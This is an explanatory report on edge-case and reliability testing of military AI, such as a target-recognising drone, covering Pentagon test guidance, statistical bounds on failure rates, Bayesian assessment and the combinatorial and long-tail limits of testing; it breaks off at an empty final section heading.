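# Edge-Case Testing of Military AI: Why Reliability Is Harder to Show as Situations Grow More Complex

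## What edge-case testing is and how it differs from ordinary testing

Edge-case testing is the deliberate search for situations in which a system fails. Engineers use it on many kinds of software and machinery, and armed forces use it on weapons, vehicles and planning tools that depend on artificial intelligence (AI). It complements ordinary testing, in which testers try a system in the conditions they expect and count how often it works. Good results in one kind of testing are a poor guide to results in the other.

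An edge case is a rare or extreme situation in which a system may fail even though it works in ordinary ones. Suppose a drone must recognise armoured vehicles from the air. One version reports each vehicle to a human analyst, and another strikes the vehicle itself. Its developers have trained an image-recognition model on thousands of labelled pictures of tanks and troop carriers, and in clear weather over open fields it finds nearly every tank. But when a crew parks a tank half under a barn roof, with snow on the hull and the sun low behind it, the model labels it a shed. Some engineers use "edge case" only for a single extreme condition and call a combination of several unusual conditions a "corner case". Here, "edge case" covers both, because testers look for them in much the same way.

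People can create edge cases, just as snow and sunlight can. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) gives the examples of a commercial vehicle made to look like a military truck and a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where civilians and irregular fighters drive the same model. Callahan, who works for the AI company Scale AI, warns that a model may score almost perfectly in a sterile test and still meet countless cases like these on a battlefield.

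Factors are conditions that can vary in a test, such as light, terrain, snow, jamming and the presence of civilians. The operating envelope is the stated tasks, places, times and conditions in which commanders may use the system, for instance daylight reconnaissance over farmland. Coverage is the share of relevant conditions and combinations that the tests have sampled. A hundred flights in July give no coverage of snow. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) publishes much of the open guidance on the subject. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses "coverage" to mean the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. This differs from code coverage, which measures how much of a program's source code runs during a test, because testers could run every line of the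 drone's software without showing it a tank in snow.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Suppose the drone finds 99 of every 100 tanks but also marks one in 50 farm tractors as a tank. It is reliable at finding tanks, but it may not be safe. If the reporting version marks a tractor, an analyst spends a few seconds rejecting the mistake, but the striking version may kill the farmer. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the testers state which failures they counted.

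The Department of Defense uses "reliable" more loosely. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the later stages of testing for AI systems, describes reliable AI as having well-defined uses, giving consistent and accurate outputs, and recovering quickly from errors. Mean time between failures, the usual engineering measure of reliability, does not suit AI well. Software does not wear out, as the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out, and a learned model's errors are unpredictable in both timing and size.

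### The stages of military testing

Armed forces use a formal process called test and evaluation to gather and judge evidence about new equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force has traditionally divided this process into two parts.

During developmental testing, while engineers are still building the system, testers check whether each component, and then the whole system, meets its technical specification and the contract. For the drone, they would check that the camera resolves a tank from the required height and that the model reaches the required accuracy. Operational testing comes next and examines whether typical users can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. An analyst who receives forty false reports an hour may miss the one true report, even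 though every component met its specification. Live-fire testing, which accompanies operational testing, examines whether a system survives attack and whether a weapon has its intended effect. For AI systems, the Department of Defense manual extends live-fire testing to attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting the data from which it learns.

A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers. One that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes both enters service. This sequence worked well for most Air Force weapons for about 70 years, but the National Academies committee concluded that it does not work for AI. Models in service are certain to encounter conditions that were not in their training data, and developers then have to retrain them, so a drone in use next year may run a different model from the one that passed testing.

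The Pentagon's answer is to merge the stages into a continuous process that starts in early research and continues after fielding. It gives two reasons for testing autonomous systems after it has accepted them: their uses are often too complex to test completely beforehand, and many of the failures with grave consequences are very rare. Its formal policies don't yet fully reflect this approach. In March 2026, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

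### Estimating a failure rate and searching for failures

Either kind of testing can take place at any of these stages. In representative testing, testers sample situations in the proportions they expect in use. If they expect a tenth of the drone's missions to take place in fog, they run a tenth of the test flights in fog. The failure rate in the sample is then an estimate of the failure rate in use, with a margin of error that depends on the number of trials.

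In edge-case testing, a tester or a search program picks situations that look likely to cause a failure, rather than sampling them in proportion to how often they are expected in use. Each result often guides the choice of the next situation. The test produces a list of failures and the conditions that led to each one, which both the developers and the officer writing the operating envelope can use.

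The list does not contain a failure rate. Suppose that testers search 100 situations, all with snow, low sun and a half-hidden tank, and the drone fails in 40 of them. Suppose also that such conditions make up 1% of what the drone meets on its missions, and that it fails in 0.1% of everything else. Its failure rate in use is then

0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. Now send the same drone to a winter campaign in which the hard conditions make up 20% of what it meets:

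0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.001 ≈ 0.081,

or about one in 12. The drone and the search result are the same in both places. Only the frequency of the hard conditions has changed, and the search did not measure that.

This calculation also assumes that the testers chose at random among snowy, low-sun, half-hidden tanks. If they instead used a search that picks new cases based on earlier failures, the cases will cluster around the worst conditions, and "40 in 100" will mostly measure how good the search was. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the failure rate in real use, but only if they know how much more often the search picked each condition than it would occur in practice.

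A clean record in representative testing has the opposite weakness. Suppose the drone passes 100 representative trials without a failure, but mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in one situation in 1,000. The chance that 100 independent trials all miss the problem is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. Over 10,000 encounters, the same drone would make about ten such mistakes. The clean record is still strong evidence against common failures, since a drone that failed in a tenth of all situations would have had less than one chance in 30,000 of passing all 100 trials. But the failures that worry people most in a weapon are often uncommon.

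War complicates the comparison further because the enemy can change how often each situation occurs. Once tank crews learn that a certain netting defeats the drone, they will all want it, and a one-in-1,000 situation may soon be common. The estimated failure rate is then out of date, while the entry for that situation in the list of failures is more useful than before. But a search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the system may be robust or the search may have been weak.

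A military therefore needs both kinds of testing and needs to keep them separate. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense expects most systems with learned components to require separate assessments of average and worst-case performance, possibly with different methods. Its operational-testing manual makes this separation harder. It requires a set of test data that developers never see, which should represent operational conditions but also include new kinds of examples from outside the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. If testers do not record which examples they chose as typical and which they added because they were unusual, they cannot use the overall score to estimate how often the system will fail in use or to identify its worst-case performance.

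Recent plans put different weight on ordinary and edge-case testing. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, for a common system to test AI models from any supplier. It would combine benchmarks for specific missions with automated red-teaming, in which a program simulates an attacker. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* covers an October 2026 letter about a new programme for autonomous systems. In it, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts. Combat is the most representative test possible, but it reveals a rare failure only after that failure has happened in combat.

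### Three search methods in the Pentagon's guidance

The September 2025 guidebook from the Department of Defense contains three methods that work by searching.

In adversarial testing, testers play the enemy. They use simulated opposing forces, and AI that imitates an opponent, to find a system's weak points, and they assess how each weakness would affect the mission. They repeat the cycle with different attacks as they learn more about the system. Against the drone, a team might drape netting over tanks, paint tank outlines on tarpaulins or jam the radio link at the moment of recognition. Finding and reducing these vulnerabilities is expected to help the system hold up better in contested environments. The guidebook lists three limits. Assumptions about the adversary may be wrong, the infrastructure and staff cost money, and repeated attacks wear out equipment, so a programme may need spare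 drones to test. The first limit is the hardest to fix by spending more, because a team can only imitate tactics it has thought of.

Automated outlier search and boundary testing run on a model of the system, usually in simulation. Outlier detection picks out results that lie far from the rest, for example by their z-score, the number of standard deviations between a result and the mean. Boundary search looks for places where the output changes quickly. Suppose a simulation lowers the sun step by step, and the drone's detection rate stays near 95% until the sun is 14 degrees above the horizon, then drops to 30% at 11 degrees. The program would spend its next runs between 14 and 11 degrees, then vary snow and cover there. This gives testers an efficient description of where the system works safely and effectively, and a short list of conditions worth testing in real flights. The method depends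 on sufficiently representative models and simulations, and connecting them to the statistical tools costs extra. If simulated snow lacks the glare of real snow, the search will put the boundary in the wrong place.

Failure path testing is closer to traditional software work. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error or an unwanted outcome. Testers feed the system invalid or unexpected inputs, cut its network connection or exhaust its memory, and watch how it responds. One common technique, fuzz testing, generates large numbers of random inputs. With the drone, testers might freeze the video feed for two seconds while it is tracking a tank. The drone could drop the track, alert the analyst, or keep aiming at where the tank used to be. Testers want to verify that the software recovers, or at least fails predictably and safely. But complex systems have too many failure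 paths to map them all, and simulating the failures may require special test environments. The tests can also raise false alarms or miss failures that don't appear immediately.

The Department of Defense does not claim that the methods in its guidebook guarantee success, and its descriptions of these three include no figures on how many failures each one finds. It lists coverage among the problems that outlier search and failure path testing help with, but not among those that adversarial testing helps with. That seems right, because a team that defeats the drone in an afternoon has found one way to do it but has tested hardly any other conditions.

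### Why learned systems need the search more

Testers of older weapons also look for weak points, but they can use physics to predict much of the behavior they don't test. If a howitzer behaves well at two ranges, engineers can calculate with some confidence how it will behave in between. The standard statistical approach, design of experiments, relies on this predictability. Testers measure performance at a spread of points and fill in the gaps by assuming that performance changes smoothly between them. Engineers usually know in advance where it will change abruptly instead, as it does for aircraft and shells near the speed of sound.

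Small changes in a learned model's input can produce large changes in its output, and according to the Department of Defense, in most cases no physical or empirical theory can predict where these will occur. A drone might recognise a tank from 1,000 and 1,200 metres but miss it from 1,100. In such cases, design of experiments tends to make the system look more predictable than it is and fails to identify its worst behaviour. The department therefore recommends red-teaming in sequence, with each test informing the next, to find failures between the points of a conventional test plan. The word "edge" can mislead, because a learned system's failures may be scattered through the middle of the operating envelope, in conditions that look quite ordinary to a person.

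The same sensitivity makes failures hard to reproduce. Even if testers fly the drone over the same tank at the same hour, the model may not get exactly the same picture, so a failure on Monday may not recur on Tuesday. Testers then have to decide whether the failure was a persistent problem or a chance result of one flight.

How far this separates AI from other software is debatable. The Department of Defense treats AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", for which standard test methods are enough. In a later guidebook on autonomous systems, the department concedes that large, complex programs can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even without machine learning. The difference is probably one of degree, though a large one.

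Language models, which staffs can use to summarise intelligence or draft plans, add a further problem because people often use them for tasks their developers never trained them to do. Testers therefore have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably, not just how well it does a given task. The manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

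Older weapons also have an operator. A gunner who sees haze over the target can wait, move or hold fire, so nobody has to test the gun for that particular haze. Operators also find new uses for their equipment. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for static targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense observes that an autonomous system has to make such adjustments itself, and testers have to check that it can. For weapons that select and engage targets on their own, US Directive 3000.09 requires plans for testing under realistic conditions to be in place before formal development begins.

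Keeping a person in the process, as the reporting version of the drone does, may reduce the amount of testing needed by less than one would hope. The Department of Defense gives the example of missile defence, where operators can have too little time to intervene effectively, or may trust or distrust the system without judging the case in front of them. An analyst with hundreds of drone reports to clear before dark could be in a similar position.

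## Statistical theory: how many trials a reliability claim needs

The number of trials in a representative test limits how low a failure rate the test can support. This limit applies to any system, with or without AI. Modest reliability claims require hundreds of trials and strong ones require tens of thousands or more, even if none of them fail.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the drone from the previous section makes n attempts to recognise a tank and succeeds every time. Call its unknown probability of failing in any one attempt p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a clean record would take remarkable luck, so testers rule out every value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

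p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Thirty live trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 failure-free trials, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 29,956. At a test range that runs four independent trials a day, the 299 would take about eleven weeks and the 29,956 more than 20 years.

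The result is an upper limit, so after 30 clean trials the drone may fail 9% of the time or hardly ever. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95%" means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the drone's failure rate is below the limit. To claim that, an assessor also needs a view, formed before the test, of how reliable the drone was likely to be.

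A test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A drone that fails once in 200 attempts has half the failure rate that a 1% requirement allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even a drone that fails once in 1,000 attempts would be rejected about a quarter of the time.

### When a trial fails

To allow for one failure, testers add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

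(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

One failure in 30 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 9.5% to about 14.9%. If one trial fails, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
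| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Before they start, testers have to decide how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473. This gives the drone two ways to pass, so a drone that fails in exactly 1% of trials would pass the test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

After a failure, engineers often prefer to fix the fault and start a fresh count. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) builds on this result. In that paper's example, an assessor with no strong prior opinion wants a 99% probability that a program will handle its next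 46 tasks. That takes 4,602 tasks without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one of them fails. If the failure comes on task 4,000, a fresh count requires 4,602 more tasks, while keeping the old record requires 5,229.

### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to life-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the program would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

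Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found an exception for programs that rarely receive inputs. A flight-control program takes in ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail on a ten-hour flight. A program that handles one input a month has far fewer. If each test of such a program takes a tenth of a second, testers could show the same level of reliability in 16 days. This exception could help with image recognition and planning aids, because testers can run stored pictures or scenarios much faster than events unfold in a war. But testers must determine whether each answer is right. To check the drone's answer, someone has to know what was under the netting, and there may be no right answer to compare with a battle plan that nobody carried out.

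The second paper, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To establish an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first need to observe a billion. Different statistical assumptions change the figures somewhat, but testers can still observe several orders of magnitude fewer hours than they would need to show that a system meets its safety requirements.

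Self-driving cars face the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing that their rates are no higher than human drivers' would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

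*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to decide when a road test may stop. Engineers divide −ln(α) by the highest rate of hazardous behaviour they will accept, where α is the chance they will tolerate of passing a vehicle whose rate is higher. With α at 5%, the required test length is again about three divided by the accepted rate.

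Much military AI doesn't need the reliability of a civil airliner. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy calls for advanced technology, even though simple designs protect better against malfunctions. A reconnaissance drone that misses one tank in 100 may be well worth having, and the 299 trials needed to show that rate may be practical. But the acceptable error rate falls as the number of uses grows. If an army expects its strike drones to make a million identifications in a campaign and will accept no more than ten wrongful strikes, it needs a rate no higher than 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean trials to show.

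Some defence researchers think these calculations are worth doing where they are feasible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a programme that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

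### Assumptions that military AI breaks

The zero-failure bound assumes independent trials, an unchanged system and test conditions that match those in use. Military AI strains all of these assumptions.

Trials are rarely independent, because difficult conditions come in clusters. Suppose the drone makes 300 passes over tanks, ten on each of 30 flights, and the passes on each flight share light, ground and weather. If all ten passes on a flight always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent trials and an upper limit of 9.5%, although they may report 300 trials and a limit of 1%. If the results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction gives the equivalent of about 55 independent trials and a limit of just over 5%.

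*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a similar example of clustered failures, in which a self-driving car makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who ignores even a very slight correlation between test results may, in the worst case, be seriously overconfident in a system. In combat, a brigade's drones may all fail on the same snowy morning if they all run the same model.

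Software updates violate the assumption that the system stays unchanged. Strictly speaking, a retrained model is a new, untested system. A programme that flies 25 trials a month and retrains its model every month never has more than 25 trials of any one model, so the upper limit on its failure rate stays at about 11%.

When developers claim that a new version is no worse than the old one, the amount of testing it needs depends on how sure assessors are of that claim. Zhao, Salako and their co-authors calculated this effect for a self-driving car. In their example, assessors had strong evidence for version A's design and needed 69 million miles without a death to accept that it was as safe as human drivers. If they are certain that version B is no worse, it needs no further test miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, it needs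 about 170 million, which is more than version A needed, because the strong evidence was about version A's design. The same figures apply if the company moves an unchanged car to a new city. Being 99% sure would be hard to justify for a retrained image model, because retraining can raise overall accuracy and still make the model worse at something it used to do well.

Finally, wartime conditions differ from those on the test range. Suppose the drone passes 299 trials, six of them in snow with a low sun, because such conditions are expected to be rare in peacetime. Six clean trials allow a failure rate of up to 39% in those conditions. In the winter campaign from the previous section, where a fifth of situations are like these, the drone could fail about 8% of the time, even though the full test seemed to support a rate below 1%. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, the testers have no trials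 against it, so their record is compatible with any failure rate against that decoy.

More flights over the same range don't solve this. Littlewood and Strigini described the difficulty for ordinary software. Nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment places on software, so testers could not convert a failure rate from one environment into one for another. Structural engineers, by contrast, can load a part beyond anything it will meet in service and infer that it will survive lighter loads.

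### Evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods let an assessor include what the engineers knew before the first trial, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it as results come in.

An assessor could invent a prior that is too generous. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako and their co-authors applied to self-driving cars, is meant to prevent this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the system.

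For the drone, the least favourable prior after a clean test puts a 90% probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% probability on a rate just above the 1% limit. The odds that the drone is acceptable start at 9 to 1, and the assessor needs 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, so the assessor needs 76 clean trials instead of 299. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 517, and one who starts 50% confident needs 296, almost the same as under the zero-failure bound. By the same calculation, the 275 million miles for self-driving cars falls to 69 million if the assessor starts with strong confidence and rises to 476 million if the assessor starts with weak confidence.

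The claim then depends on whether the 90% is justified. For a car, Zhao, Salako and their co-authors suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that brings the car to a safe stop and is built without machine learning, so that engineers can check it by conventional means. This is harder to arrange for target recognition, because a simple monitor can keep a drone inside a boundary on a map but cannot tell a tractor from a tank.

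A developer's past record provides only limited support for a reliability claim. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, it has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. After five successes, that is about 86%, assuming that the new project resembles the old ones. They also found that an assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours can claim a median of a million hours between failures only by essentially believing the claim before the test begins.

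Cautious assessors also need many more trials. In the example with 46 tasks, Salako and Muhammad replaced the full prior with a partial statement that was consistent with it. The number of failure-free tasks required rose from 4,602 to 46,861. With nine failures, the requirement rose from 46,239 to 245,460. Under some partial statements, after one failure, no number of later successes could support the claim.

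How testers record failures can matter just as much. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's manoeuvres. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. As long as it made no mistakes, it didn't matter whether the log distinguished between these errors. After one mistake, an assessor whose log recorded only "failure" could regain confidence with enough further successes, but one who knew the mistake was a missed danger, and whose prior evidence covered only the total failure rate, never could.

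This happens because the total rate does not show how a good monitor's mistakes divide between false alarms and misses. A sceptic may therefore suppose that a good monitor almost never misses a danger, and conclude from a single miss that the monitor is bad. A less detailed log makes this doubt harder to see but does not resolve it. Evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes each kind of mistake removes the problem. The result is extreme because it comes from assuming the worst at every step, but it still has a practical use. Testers of the drone should record missed tanks and misidentified tractors separately, and they need prior evidence about both.

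### Evidence from components and trends

Engineers can also test a system's components separately and combine the results. This often works well for hardware. If three computers vote on each output and each fails independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail in only about three runs in a trillion.

Programs that different teams write for the same task do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is likely to fail on it too. The half-hidden tank in the snow is probably hard for any image model, especially if the models were trained on similar pictures.

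Testing whether two versions of a program fail independently also takes too many trials. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often, engineers could run them for 100 years without seeing a joint failure.

Reliability growth models instead extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers find and fix faults. The Department of Defense includes performance growth curves among its methods for autonomous systems. Butler and Finelli tried such a model on a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the level required for a life-critical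 system, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The gains also shrink much earlier than that. In test data from a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the rest take longer to find and each matters less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most growth models leave out.

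*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars, whose software changed during the tests. In the 2020 study, several of the same researchers called such forecasts valuable for planning but argued against basing safety decisions directly on them, because a model that is usually accurate for a system can still occasionally be badly wrong.

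Edge-case testing can find faults faster than waiting for them to appear, but the number of faults it finds is a poor measure of how much safer the system has become. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years of operation with faults that each cause one every five years. Fixing many rare faults may improve safety less than fixing a few common ones. They conclude that neither targeted scenarios nor ordinary driving is always better at improving safety.

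## Theory of complexity: why situations outnumber tests

If the drone passes 299 trials, its testers can claim a failure rate below 1% for the mix of conditions they sampled. They need another 299 trials in snow at dusk, or in any other single condition, to make the same claim about that condition. The number of conditions therefore matters as much as the number of trials, and it grows because conditions combine, events happen in different orders and rare situations keep appearing. Enemies also look for situations the testers left out, and wars bring equipment and missions that the testers did not anticipate.

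### Combinations and sequences

Suppose the testers choose 12 factors, such as cloud, sun angle, snow depth and jamming, and divide each into four levels. Every factor multiplies the number of combinations by four, so there are

4^12 = 16,777,216

combinations. Three more factors bring the total to 4^15, or about 1.07 billion. At a range that runs four trials a day, one trial of each of the 16.8 million combinations would take about 11,500 years. A simulator that runs 1,000 trials a second would finish them in under five hours and the billion in 12 days. With ten levels per factor instead of four, though, the original 12 factors have a trillion combinations, and the same simulator would need about 32 years.

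Real lists of factors are much longer. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists ten for weather alone, including humidity, wind and visibility. It also lists terrain (vegetation, obstacles, the hardness and colour of the ground), background clutter (pedestrians, wildlife, radio traffic), the enemy's possible actions, and friendly forces with different roles and ways of communicating. All of these can vary in number, distance and timing. The department estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. That estimate may be low, because the 25 weather, terrain and clutter factors give about a quadrillion combinations at four levels each, although many of those, such as deep snow in extreme heat, cannot occur.

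Testers choose the levels of each factor. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that they must divide continuous factors into a finite set of values before they can count combinations. If they test sun angles of 5, 20, 40 and 60 degrees, they may learn that the drone fails at 5 and works at 20, but not that its detection rate falls sharply as the angle drops from 14 to 11 degrees.

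The number of combinations would matter less if each factor affected the model independently. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives an example with three disturbances to an image. If a model is right 90% of the time under the first, 80% under the second and 70% under the third, and the effects are independent, it will be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three together. Testers could then measure each level of each factor alone, which for the drone means 37 test conditions instead of 16.8 million. But a model that finds lane markings in a foggy image and in a blurred image may miss them when the image is both foggy and blurred.

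Order multiplies the cases again. With three disturbances, each absent or at one of five strengths, there are 216 combinations. If the order in which they occur matters, the 75 combinations of two disturbances each have two orders and the 125 combinations of three each have six, so the total is

1 + 15 + (2 × 75) + (6 × 125) = 916.

Jamming that starts before the drone finds a tank may only delay its search, but jamming that starts a second later may leave the drone following the tank's old position. A mission that passes through two of the 16.8 million combinations in succession has about 281 trillion possible sequences. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told a workshop at the US nuclear regulator that measures of test adequacy must account for sequences of inputs as well as combinations.

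### The long tail

Most of these combinations are rare, but testing just the common ones works only if the rest together make up little of what the system encounters. In a long tail, each kind of situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a notable share.

Testers can estimate that share without knowing what the missing situations are. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a formula that, according to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), still has many uses, including speech recognition. Suppose the drone's logs contain 10,000 encounters, and analysts sort them into types. If 500 types occur exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a type not in the logs is about

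(types seen once) / (encounters) = 500 / 10,000 = 5%.

We can see why by removing one encounter from the logs and checking whether the other 9,999 include its type. They lack it only if that type occurred once, which is true for 500 of the 10,000 encounters. So 5% of the encounters would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and the next encounter has about the same chance of being new.

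The 5% is a share of encounters, which could include a hundred unseen types or a million. It also depends on how finely analysts sort encounters into types. Almost every encounter is new if each arrangement of tank, tree and shadow counts as a type, but almost none is if only the vehicle counts. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception (2023)* notes that "case" can mean anything from a whole driving situation to a changed patch of pixels, and that a rare case need not be difficult, even if developers never saw it. Even if the drone correctly handles four in five encounters with unseen types, its failures in the rest amount to 1% of all encounters, which is the most a 1% requirement allows.

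Engineers gain less from fixing each failure as it appears when failures are spread across a long tail of rare hazards. Suppose two drones both fail in 1% of encounters. The first has ten hazards, each of which causes a failure once in 1,000 encounters. The second has 10,000 hazards, each of which causes a failure once in a million. After 10,000 encounters, the first drone has almost certainly met all its hazards, and if every fix works, its failure rate drops to nearly zero. The second has met about 100 of its hazards, so its failure rate drops only to 0.99%. Even after a million encounters, its rate would be about 0.37%.

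Phil Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that, with enough rare surprises, a process of driving, failing and fixing may never make a self-driving car acceptably safe, so the car must also detect when it has met something new. His later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* says that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, partly because ordinary things combine in new ways. For example, a driver at a stop sign on a fixed pole should stop and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the driver has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Similarly, the drone could meet a tank, a tow cable and a tractor, each familiar from its training data, and have to recognise that a farmer is hauling away an abandoned vehicle.

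Koopman also doubts that every fix works. He cites a US school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. A larger fleet driving in more cities also encounters more of the tail. Still, Koopman presents the ceiling as a possibility. He argues that the important question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. Armies could get some evidence on this from their own logs. If the share of new types falls quickly as the logs grow, the tail is short, and fixing failures one by one may be enough.

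Developers also have few examples of rare hazards to learn from. To collect 100 examples of a hazard that occurs once in a million encounters, they would need about 100 million encounters. In *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) describe the seemingly endless number of low-probability situations as a critical bottleneck to making self-driving cars as safe as human drivers.

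### Enemies who look for the untested case

An enemy who discovers a rare failure, such as the drone missing tanks under netting, can make it common. The Good–Turing estimate then no longer applies, because it relies on past frequencies.

The enemy also has an easier search than the testers, because it needs to find only one failure while they need to find nearly all of them. Suppose 1,000 of the 16.8 million combinations defeat the drone. Testers who try a million different combinations at random will find about 60 of the 1,000. If the engineers fix all 60, an enemy choosing combinations at random will still find one of the other 940 after about 18,000 attempts on average. Enemies can also improve on random guessing by watching which of their vehicles survive or by taking apart a crashed drone. In experiments, programs that play the enemy can use the results of earlier attempts to choose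 the next one.

An enemy's ability to fool a drone is limited. No army can control the weather, and tank crews who survive a drone's pass may not know whether the netting, the light or luck saved them. Some disguises cost more than the tanks they protect. The drone's developers can also retrain its model so that a trick that worked last month may fail, but testers then need to run new trials.

The failure rate in use depends partly on how hard the enemy searches for situations in which the system fails, so a test programme can estimate that rate only for a given enemy with given tactics.

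### Situations that nobody listed

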